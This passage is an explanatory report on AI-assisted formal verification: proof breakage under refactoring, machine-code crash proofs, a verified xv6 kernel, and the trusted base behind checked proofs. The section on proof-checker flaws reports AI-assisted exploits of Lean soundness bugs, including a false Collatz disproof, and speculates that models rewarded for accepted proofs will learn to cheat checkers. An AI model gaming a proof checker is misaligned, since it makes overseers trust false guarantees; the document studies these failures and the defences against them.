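The step `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition, and `omega` proves facts of arithmetic. Suppose a developer moves the calculation into a helper function:

```lean
def remainder (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := remainder n
```

Now `unfold lastDigit` produces the goal `remainder n < 10`. `omega` doesn't unfold `remainder`, so the proof fails even though the theorem is still true. Changing the first step to `unfold lastDigit remainder` fixes the proof.

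In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (October 2026), Mandiga and Li measured how often proofs break when a program is refactored. They made 458 altered versions of programs from the VERINA benchmark, used Lean to prove that each behaved exactly like the original, and checked whether the original proofs still worked without edits. When the change moved code into a helper function, an average of only 4% of the benchmark's human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs by three specialised models.

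On tasks with both human and model proofs, the models' proofs also survived more often across all the changes, by 16 to 20 percentage points. But there were only 21 to 25 such tasks, all short, and the human proofs had been written as a quality check, without later changes in mind. Different proofs of the same theorem by the same model also varied widely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models' proofs survive changes better than people's, though there is much stronger evidence that both kinds usually break.

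No style of proof survived every kind of change to the code. Some proofs began by stating that the function equals its original body, which Lean can confirm by calculation. These still worked after code moved into a helper function, but failed when the body changed, for example when the two branches of a conditional were swapped. Proofs that automatically simplified the function's definition survived such changes more often, but failed more often when code moved into a helper.

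Mandiga and Li repaired 109 of 139 failures simply by adding the helper's name to one step of the proof, as in the example above. The models they tested were small, and a current agent could presumably make this kind of repair in one attempt.

### Solvers and small edits

Proofs in Dafny and Verus can also break because the SMT solver has to find most of the steps again each time the tool checks the program. If a fact holds for every list, for example, the solver has to choose which of infinitely many lists to apply it to. It chooses by rules of thumb and stops if it reaches a time limit.

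Small edits, such as renaming a variable, reordering two conditions or adding an unrelated function, may change the choices a solver makes, so that it times out on a formula it used to solve in a second. Upgrading the solver can have the same effect. *Mariposa*, a study cited by Mandiga and Li, measured this instability by changing solver queries in ways that don't affect their meaning.

An unstable proof can fail after an unrelated change, although it doesn't let a false statement through. For example, a developer changes the wording of an invoice reminder, and the build fails at a function that nobody has touched for months. The usual remedies are to write out intermediate steps, split large functions, and hide definitions that the solver doesn't need. The obligations from `PayAll` are at little risk because they use only addition and comparison, which a solver can always decide.

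### Proof repair

Proof repair starts from the old proof and changes as little of it as possible. Mandiga and Li describe several earlier tools. PUMPKIN PATCH uses an example of how someone adapted one proof to make the same kind of change to others. Its successor carries proofs over when a developer replaces a data type with an equivalent one. Baldur gives a language model the failed proof and the error message, much as today's agents do.

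When a change preserves behaviour, an even simpler method is to keep the old function and its proof unchanged, and prove in Lean that the new function always returns the same result. Any theorem about the old function's results then also holds for the new one. Mandiga and Li's software had to prove that each altered program equals the original, and for four of the five kinds of change, a fixed list of standard proof steps succeeded in 408 of 410 cases. For the fifth kind, swapping the two sides of an operation such as addition, the steps succeeded in only 50 of 122 cases, because functions that call themselves usually need a proof by induction, which the list didn't include.

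Many everyday changes are meant to alter behaviour. If the owner decides that credit notes should increase the day's allowance, `left` can rise above the original limit and the specification of `PayAll` has to change too. The model then has to find a new invariant, and the old proof is only a starting point. Larger proofs can also take longer to adapt. An agent took eleven hours to adapt the smart contract's proof after recompilation.

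### Libraries of theorems

A proof is less likely to break when code changes if it relies on theorems about a function rather than on the function's body. Suppose a proof uses only the facts that `sort` returns a sorted list and keeps all the elements. If somebody replaces `sort` with a faster version, they have to prove those two facts again, but every proof that uses only those facts still works.

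Programmers have large libraries of code to build on, but comparable libraries of theorems about code are scarce. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that builds such libraries automatically. The system has a model solve thousands of tasks, then generalises the solutions. For example, one task was to sort numbers by their last digit. The system generalised the solution's insertion function to work with any sorting criterion, along with the theorem that insertion neither loses nor duplicates elements. Finally, it merges overlapping results from different tasks, and Lean rechecks everything.

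This produced 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems from 4,191 tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave three models 30 minutes per task on three benchmarks. The library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0%, and a second library made from other tasks in the same benchmark raised it to 78.5%. They also removed the human-written supporting theorems from tasks in existing Lean projects. Success averaged 56.3% without those theorems and 77.0% with an automatically built replacement. GLM 5.2, one of the three models, had a success rate of 81% with the replacement and 84% with the original theorems.

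Most of the library's benefit came from generalising and merging the solutions. On one benchmark, a model solved 69% of tasks with no library, 72% when it could look up the raw solutions, and 85% with the finished library. With generalised but unmerged results, it solved only 65%, probably because the useful theorems were hard to find among 17,000 entries.

EUREKA solved nearly all of VERINA with no such library and no time limit. For small tasks, a library therefore seems to save time more than it extends what models can prove. It may matter more where basic definitions are missing. Among problems about random processes, EUREKA proved 97% of those that could be stated directly with Lean's existing libraries and 72% of those that involved concepts the libraries lacked.

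### What the benchmarks leave out

Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and VERINA and AlgoVeri consist mainly of single functions or operations. Vero's projects average about 17 functions each. SWE-Proof's tasks come from large projects, but its proofs cover only the repaired part. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a library with thousands of functions that depend on one another.

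Specifications mostly leave out speed too. *AxDafny* (2026) verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competitive-programming problems. It then compiled those 52 programs to Python and ran the original tests; 6 passed, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Python is slow, so the result exaggerates the problem, but a specification that covers only the output doesn't require an agent to choose a fast algorithm. A developer could also require a proof that the program stays within a certain number of steps, but that would make the proof harder and still wouldn't predict the running time in seconds.

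Apart from the Iris work, the main benchmarks here rarely involve concurrency. They also have little input or output and no user interfaces. `PayAll` is typical, because it only adds up numbers and never contacts a bank. A version that paid the invoices would have to send each order over a connection that can fail and record the payment on a disk that can also fail. If the program crashes between those two steps, `spent` no longer matches the money that has left the account, even though the proof about `PayAll` is still valid.

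## Proving existing open-source software free of crashes

The library that reads PDF files for the invoice assistant is far larger than `PayAll`, and its developers probably didn't plan for it to be verified. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, published proofs about existing software of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The main property is that a program doesn't crash, whatever file it receives.

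### From a test to a theorem

All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually runs open-source software on generated inputs. A test entry point is the small program that passes these inputs to a library. Here is one for an invented function that records where each line of a text invoice ends:

```c
size_t *line_ends(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint16_t count = 0;
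  for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    if (data[i] == '\n') count++;            // count the line ends

  size_t *ends = malloc(count * sizeof(size_t));
  if (ends == NULL) return NULL;

  size_t k = 0;
  for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    if (data[i] == '\n') ends[k++] = i;      // record each position
  return ends;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  free(line_ends(data, size));
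  return 0;
}
```

The testing software calls the second function millions of times with different data. It reports a bug if the program crashes, uses memory it has no right to use, or fails an assertion, which is a check that a programmer has written into the code. Anthropic kept this definition of failure and replaced the generated inputs with all inputs up to a certain size. In words, the theorem is:

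```
for every sequence of bytes shorter than 64 MB:
  the compiled program, run on it in the modelled computer,
  exits normally, with no crash, no memory error
  and no failed assertion
```

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such sequences. Memory errors need to be mentioned separately because many don't cause a crash. Taken literally, "exits normally" also rules out endless loops, though a file could still keep the program running for hours.

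Starting from tests avoids most of the work of writing specifications. The developers who wrote the entry points had already decided which functions should withstand outside data, and OpenNET reports that software automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. The theorem includes a check on results only if the entry point does, for instance by asserting that decompressed data equals the original.

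### Why the proofs concern machine code

The theorem is about the bytes that a compiler produced for RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors. As with the smart-contract proofs, this means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because any mistake it made in translation is in the code that Claude has to prove correct.

Verifying machine code also avoids the need for a mathematical description of each programming language, because one description of the processor serves every compiler and language, and even handwritten instructions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing language descriptions and tools among the main reasons verification is rare, and gives COBOL, an old language still in wide use, as an example. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that a processor description is simpler than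 one of a source language, which leaves less to trust.

These advantages come at the price of very long proofs. In the example, `ends[k++] = i` is a single statement, but a compiler might turn it into four instructions:

```
t = k << 3          // 8 × k, because each entry takes 8 bytes
t = ends + t        // address of entry k
memory[t] = i       // store the position
k = k + 1
```

For the store, the proof has to show that all eight bytes at `t` belong to the block that `malloc` returned, and that neither address calculation wrapped round at 2⁶⁴. It also has to show that the store changes nothing else the program depends on, such as the function's return address or `malloc`'s records of free memory. C programmers take these facts for granted, but machine code has only registers and numbered bytes. Each program contains its own copy of the parts of the standard C library it uses, so the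 proof has to cover `malloc` too.

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. All the proofs together come to about 180 million lines. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project. If both totals are right, more than four-fifths of the lines Claude wrote are not in the finished proofs.

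### When a proof gets stuck

The function `line_ends` has a bug. `count` is a 16-bit number, so it can hold values only up to 65,535. If a file has 65,537 line ends, `count` wraps round to 1. The function then reserves space for one position but writes 65,537, overwriting half a megabyte of other data. Random testing could easily miss this, because it mostly uses short inputs, which run faster.

Anyone who tries to prove the function correct will find the bug. The store is safe only if k < `count`. The natural way to prove this is to show that, throughout the first loop, `count` equals the number of line ends seen so far. This invariant holds until `count` reaches 65,535. At the next line end, `count` wraps to 0, although the true number is 65,536. The invariant fails for exactly the files that trigger the bug, so the failed proof also shows how to build such a file.

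Declaring `count` as a `size_t`, which is 64 bits here, fixes the function. The proof then succeeds using the size limit. A file under 64 MB has fewer than 2²⁶ line ends, so 8 × `count` is far below 2⁶⁴.

Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the existing tests had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others were logic errors. These libraries were already under continual automatic testing, so this is strong evidence that proof attempts find bugs that random inputs seldom reach. The total doesn't measure how many of the bugs an attacker could use. A bug that needs a 50 MB file and a particular memory layout may never hurt anyone.

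After a repair, the proof applies only to the repaired program, so people who still run the old version keep the bug. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, the specifications of those it could not prove, and previously unreleased parts of the trusted base. Outsiders can therefore check at least part of the work. Since Anthropic could not prove some entry points, the 239 are only the successes, and the next few hundred may be harder.

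### What the theorem leaves out

The model describes a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under an idealised Linux. Each of these conditions leaves room for failures:

| Condition | A failure that the proof doesn't rule out |
| --- | --- |
| RISC-V processor | The same source code misbehaves on another processor |
| One thread | Two threads read files at once and corrupt a shared table |
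| Fixed memory budget | On a smaller machine `malloc` fails, and the library uses the missing block anyway |
| No dynamic linking | The system loads a different version of the C library when the program starts |
| Input under 64 MB | A counter overflows on a file of several gigabytes |
| Calls made by the test | An application uses a function that no test reaches, or releases the same document twice |
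| Hardware that works as described | A memory chip flips a bit |

The invoice assistant does not meet the first condition. Its Graviton5 server has an ARM processor, so strictly speaking none of these theorems applies to it, even if Anthropic has proved the assistant's PDF library. The assistant would still benefit, because most bugs are in the source code, and fixing them there fixes them on every processor. But some bugs depend on the processor. On Linux, C's `char` type normally runs from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. A program that uses a `char` as an index into a 256-entry table is therefore safe on RISC-V but can read memory before the start of the table on x86.

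Even when every condition holds, a library may still read 900 euros as 9,000 unless the test checks the amount. Keles is optimistic about verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and he takes little comfort from the phrase alone. Here it means that certain functions can process any file of moderate size without crashing, which partly fulfils one of the owner's eleven wishes.

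### Common processors and stronger properties

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs use musl, a much smaller one. Leip, of the security company Zellic, shows that before a plain C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. glibc also selects among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. One such function is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The version selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

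Zellic and its partner V12 began in mid-September 2026 and six weeks later released a Lean proof covering an x86 program with glibc from start to exit. They believe it is the first of its kind. The theorem guarantees that every run that gets past glibc's startup code ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a crash during startup. It also assumes a particular processor model and a kernel that grants every memory request. The result falls far short of covering 123 libraries, but it suggests that x86 makes the proofs longer, not impossible.

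Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved more than the absence of crashes. It verified libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, as unmodified ARM machine code. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean. The results depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, which is still a lot to review.

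The Anthropic study also includes an attempt to prove full correctness. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million generated programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that 99.95% gave the same result and that the other 850 or so were known corner cases. As in SWE-Proof, only tests support the claim that the description matches the real program.

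### A whole operating system

The crash proofs assume that Linux behaves as expected. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved an operating-system kernel correct at machine level. They first published the work in September. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's study. The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, which its developers did not design for verification. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

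One of their theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The computer in the theorem has eight processor cores, a disk that writes to memory on its own, interrupts that can arrive at any moment, and a power supply that can fail between any two steps. For the output to be right, the kernel has to start up, find the program on the disk, load it, share the cores among programs and recover from power cuts. The theorem starts with the machine switched off and the exact bytes of the kernel and the disk, so it doesn't depend on the compiler.

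Several cores create difficulties that a program with one thread never meets. Suppose the first core stores an amount in memory and then sets a flag to announce that the amount is ready. The second core may see the flag and still read the old amount, because processors reorder reads to save time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich model memory as a numbered log of writes:

```
1:  amount = 900
2:  ready  = 1
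```

Each time a core reads a value, it can use any position in the log that isn't older than that core's limit, and it gets the value as of that position. The second core can therefore read `ready` at position 2 and then `amount` at position 0, before the 900 was written. A fence instruction between the two reads raises the core's limit to 2, the latest position it has read from, so the second read must return 900. If a programmer forgets the fence, the proof fails, but a test may still pass a million times because the bad order occurs only with unlucky timing.

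The MachCSL framework applies separation logic to this model, dividing up the processor's registers as well as its memory. The kernel's invariants imply several general properties. No ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The file system stays consistent even if the power fails while several programs are writing to it. If a user saves the word "again" in a file and the machine restarts, the file still contains it. The assistant needs a guarantee like this to pay each invoice at most once, and a proof about a PDF library can't provide it.

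The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the work took 102 days, including the design of MachCSL. Verifying seL4, which has a similar amount of C, took about 20 person-years. The two theorems differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The agents (Claude Code) worked with substantial guidance from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who planned the framework in detail, designed many of the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. Along the way they found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official RISC-V description on which the proof relies.

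The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by running the system and checking that it responds. They also haven't proved that one program can't obtain another's secret data.

### The cost of proving more

A project in mathematics gives a rough idea of what such proofs cost. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a startup called Resolution had agents formalise a large theorem in Lean. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in a week, the same number that OpenNET reports for one program of 18,000 instructions. The tokens cost an estimated $135,000, or 22.5 cents a line. At that rate, the 180 million lines from Anthropic and Theorem would cost about $40 million, or $170,000 for each entry point.

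The true figure is probably lower, because proofs about machine code are more repetitive than research mathematics. All 239 programs also need many of the same facts about `malloc` and the startup code. Once Claude has proved these for one program, it can adapt the proofs for the next, though they may count towards the total each time. Even at $170,000, a proof for libexpat could be good value because many products use the library and could share the result, but no small business would pay that much for a proof of its own invoice assistant.

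Anthropic, which describes the study as "just the beginning", sells the model that writes the proofs, and Theorem's business is verification, so their projections deserve some caution. Extending the results from these 123 libraries to the rest of the world's software relies on three assumptions, and OpenSSL and the Nix package collection would be good tests of them.

The first is that the amount of proof grows in proportion to the amount of code. The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per kernel instruction, compared with 33 for the crash proofs. The framework and the proofs about user programs account for part of the difference, but most of it must come from concurrency, hardware and a stronger theorem. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, supports threads and contains hand-written assembly code for many processors. A price per line based on single-threaded file readers would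 probably be too low for OpenSSL.

It also matters whether the remaining software resembles what has already succeeded. Nix offers more than 100,000 packages, and many have no test entry points, so somebody would first have to decide what to prove about them. At $170,000 each, 100,000 packages would cost $17 billion. Reuse and cheaper models would have to cut that cost by a factor of a hundred or more before anyone seriously considered the project. Models have quickly improved at writing proofs, so a drop that large is possible, but the study doesn't demonstrate it.

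Finally, anyone making a projection has to assume that proofs last. Like the proofs about smart contracts, these cover only one compiled version of a program, so somebody has to adapt them for every release. With Nix, one proof could serve all users of a package version, because they normally get the same compiled program. Elsewhere, each Linux distribution compiles its own copy of libexpat, and each copy would need its own proof. The maintainers of these distributions would also have to accept the repairs and ship the program that Claude proved. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as a barrier, since people can produce verified code that nobody adopts.

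## What a checked proof still takes on trust

Suppose the invoice assistant's developers have proved in Lean that its payments on any one day add up to at most 5,000 euros. The business can still lose more than that in a day if some part of the trusted base is wrong. A fault does different damage depending on the layer it is in:

| Layer | What a fault could do to the daily limit |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions and axioms | The theorem is true, but "limit" or "day" doesn't mean what the owner thinks |
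| Proof checker | The theorem is false, and Lean accepted a bad proof of it |
| Translation to running code | The proved function obeys the limit, but the computer runs a different one |
| Compiler | The source code is right, but the machine code compares the wrong numbers |
| Runtime | The memory manager overwrites the running total |
| Foreign libraries | A library changes the amount while it builds the payment order |
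| Operating system | After a power cut, an old version of the payment log reappears |
| Processor and memory | One flipped bit turns 900 euros into 4,996 |

A flaw in the proof checker matters only if somebody submits a bad proof, but faults in the layers below can do harm whenever the program runs, even if the proof is valid.

### Definitions and axioms

The meaning of a theorem depends on every definition it uses. Suppose the developers want to show that a payment never takes the day's allowance below zero:

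```lean
theorem never_negative (left amount : Nat) : left - amount ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this theorem for every amount, including 1,500 euros when only 1,200 are left. `Nat` has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 1,200 − 1,500 as 0. With `Int`, the difference would be −300 and the theorem would be false. `never_negative` therefore guarantees nothing about payments, although somebody who knows only ordinary arithmetic would think it does.

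Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of the opposite mistake. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Trying to prove the statement exposes this mistake, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak only makes the proof easier, so people have to find it by reading the statement.

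Understanding what a checked proof establishes can require reading many definitions. The company Axiom recently used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the most intricate ones. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all their Lean.

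Axioms are easier to check, because the command `#print axioms` lists every one that a proof uses. Any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones is an extra assumption, and `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing.

The logic is probably the safest layer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. It also translates a version of that type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in a theory that mathematicians have studied for decades.

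### Flaws in the proof checker

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to prove any other statement, including that a program paying out 9,000 euros a day stays within a 5,000-euro daily limit.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It states that repeating this from any positive whole number always leads to 1, and nobody had settled it. Lean accepted the disproof and listed no suspicious axioms, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker.

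The disproof was false. Lean's checker had not checked the types of certain arguments in some data type definitions. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem and reported it on 28 July. According to de Moura's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian, nanoda checked those arguments but skipped a different check. Its maintainers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so the disproof passed only in an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

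*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a publicity stunt for Kumar's company and adds that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it cheated. It was one of at least five soundness problems in Lean that people found with AI help that summer, according to Lean's release notes (2026):

| Fixed release | Found by | What Lean failed to check | What still caught a bad proof |
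| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | That a definition contains no undefined variables | Checking the finished proof in a separate process |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | The types of some arguments in data-type definitions | The current version of nanoda |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Whether two expressions are equal, independently of earlier comparisons | nanoda |
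| 21 August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Whether certain expressions are well formed | Probably lean4lean, a third checker; nanoda had the same flaw |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Whether a counter in the runtime overflows | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Other proof assistants have the same problem. AI-assisted searches found seven soundness bugs in Rocq in 2026, which matters because Rocq checked the proofs about open-source libraries and xv6. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

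Triggering any of Lean's five bugs required deliberately constructed input. People who write proofs in good faith are very unlikely to run into one, so the bugs cast little doubt on older proofs. But a language model that gets credit for every accepted file may find such a flaw without being asked. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive.

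### Fixes and second checkers

Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and the release containing it has the same date. But fast fixes help only after somebody reports a bug, and people who rely on a proof then have to recheck it with the new version. The August fixes also added checks, such as one that inspects rules the checker itself generates. De Moura expects more bugs, saying "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

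A second checker catches a bad proof unless both checkers have a flaw that the same proof can exploit. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, had 36 entries in November 2026, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language, though some entries are variants of the same program. The arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs, and both the official checker and nanoda now reject all of them. A second check is also quick. Checking Lean's main mathematical library takes the official checker about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16, and the fastest entry about one.

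Separately written checkers can still share mistakes. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers ported the faulty part from the official checker, and nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from August. The arena's tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

### Comparing the statement and verifying the checker

A bad proof can also deceive people without any flaw in the checker. Lean lets a file redefine notation and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a theorem may not mean what its text suggests. Lean's *Comparator* deals with this in much the same way as the receiver in proof-carrying code. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and the proof arrives in another. Then the tool:

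1. processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the machine;
2. exports the finished proof as plain data that contains no runnable code;
3. confirms that the statement, and every definition it uses, matches the trusted file;
4. confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms;
5. runs the proof through Lean's checker, and through nanoda if the user asks for it.

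Comparator would have stopped the first bug in the table, but not the Collatz disproof, because the flaw behind the disproof was in the checker Comparator calls. Comparator also relies on the sandbox, and it can't help if the trusted statement is wrong.

A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is one, but it can't check Lean's proofs because it uses a different logic. lean4lean is an attempt to build a verified checker for Lean, with the proof about the checker written in Lean. That proof is unfinished, and one of the main gaps involves the same kind of definition that the Collatz disproof exploited. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Lean also still needs a complete mathematical description of its rules, because the rules are currently, in effect, whatever the official checker accepts.

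Even a finished proof would require trusting another checker to verify it and a computer to run that checker. Gödel showed that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a proof in Lean about a Lean checker must either assume that the logic is sound or show only that the checker follows the logic's rules.

Max and Thomas, who wrote that post, have bet 256 dollars on whether these defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator and experienced users take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. He argues that training on proofs will teach models to cheat, as other kinds of training have. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks that exploits are fragile and leave traces. For instance, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error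 before the definition reaches the proof checker.

Thomas's argument is a good one for famous theorems, which attract experts within hours. Proofs about software get much less attention. Hardly anyone will look through the 180 million lines of the crash proofs, and Thomas himself worries about small exploits hidden in large amounts of code. For software, it seems safer to rely on several independent checkers than on people noticing something odd.

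### Is the proved program the one that runs?

A developer can prove properties of a model and write the production program separately, as Amazon did for Cedar. Cedar's Lean model and Rust program both take a set of policies, some data about users and files, and a request, and return "allow" or "deny". Test software generates these inputs, runs both programs on them, and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong. The test software has to base its requests on the policies it generated, because requests with random names would rarely match a policy, so both programs would deny nearly all of them.

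This arrangement lets the developers write fast, ordinary Rust, but the evidence that the two programs agree is only as good as the tests. If a million random inputs produce no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs from the same generator. At a billion requests a second, the load on AWS's other policy engine, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 wrong answers a second. AWS tested that engine on 10¹⁵ real requests, for which the same calculation gives a limit of about one disagreement every four days. These estimates don't account for attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

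Code extraction avoids writing the program twice, because the proof assistant translates the proved function into an ordinary programming language. CompCert's developers, for example, use Rocq to translate their proved compiler into OCaml so that it can run. The translator becomes part of the trusted base, along with any shortcuts it uses. If developers configure it to represent unlimited whole numbers as machine integers for speed, the program can overflow even though the proved function can't.

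Extraction also removes the proofs, because the program doesn't need them to calculate its results. The assistant's `pay` function had five arguments, two of which were proofs that the payee was approved and that the amount was within the allowance, and the translated version keeps only the other three. Lean code still can't call `pay` without the proofs, but code in another language can call the translated version with 9,000 euros and any account. The developers have to check both conditions at run time when outside code calls `pay`, or prevent outside code from calling it.

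Lean compiles its own programs, but for some basic functions it runs a faster replacement instead of the definition used in proofs. An optional proof step called native evaluation runs this compiled code and relies on the result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a string function whose two versions disagreed. Through native evaluation, the company used that disagreement to get a few lines of nonsense accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof checker had no flaw here. Native evaluation adds an axiom that the compiler is right, so the proof's axiom list shows that the proof depends on it, but a program that calls such a function gives no similar warning.

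Some unproved outer layer still has to deal with the bank and the disk, and it should make as few decisions as possible. In the assistant, all decisions could go into one function:

```lean
def step (state : State) (event : Event) : State × List Order := ...
```

An event might be a new invoice or a reply from the bank. The function returns the new state and the orders to send, and the developers can prove that no sequence of events makes the orders for one day exceed 5,000 euros. The outer layer receives events, calls `step`, saves the state and sends the orders. It should be short enough for people to review and test thoroughly, but it can still break the guarantee by sending an order twice.

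### The case of lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean. Claude wrote it with little human guidance in an experiment by Kim Morrison at the organisation that develops Lean. It first produced a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main one is the round-trip law, here in simplified notation:

```
for every compression level and all data under 2³⁰ bytes:
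  decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

De Moura explains that Claude chose the size limit, about a gigabyte, to bound the number of steps in its proof, not because zlib requires it. He says a person would probably have removed it.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) had another Claude agent attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Over about 19 hours, 16 test programs ran the code 105,823,818 times on generated inputs, while tools checked for memory errors. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

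It found no memory fault in the verified code. Four inputs crashed the program, and Gopinathan traced the failures to two bugs.

The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. When a program allocated an array, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records without checking whether the sum wrapped around. A request close to 2⁶⁴ bytes therefore produced a tiny block, and the program could write past its end. Bloch's binary search had much the same mistake. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because all of Lean's proofs about programs assume that the runtime works.

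The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive lists the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the number against the archive's own size, as the standard `unzip` program does. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes could make the program stop. Claude had proved no theorems about this part of the code, so the bug did not contradict any proof. If the invoice assistant used lean-zip, anyone could have stopped it by emailing such an archive.

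Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study that tested C compilers with random programs. The study found bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert but none in its verified optimisation passes. Both cases support the view that verification works where people apply it.

The lean-zip theorem accounts for only part of the clean result, though. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and most of the attack consisted of damaged or malicious files. The clean result on those files probably owes more to the Lean language, which checks array bounds and manages memory automatically. A Java version might have done about as well on memory faults. The theorem does guarantee that no valid data comes back altered, which 105 million test runs could not establish.

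### Compilers, libraries and machines

Lean translates programs into C, and an ordinary C compiler turns the C into machine code. A mistake in either step can break a proved property without anyone changing the source. Developers can avoid trusting an ordinary C compiler by using a verified one such as CompCert, or by proving the property directly about the machine code, as Anthropic did for RISC-V.

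Foreign libraries are a risk to proof checkers as well as to applications. Lean uses GMP, a widely used library written in C, to calculate with very large numbers. According to Lean's release notes from August 2026, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such a result, which is another reason to run one.

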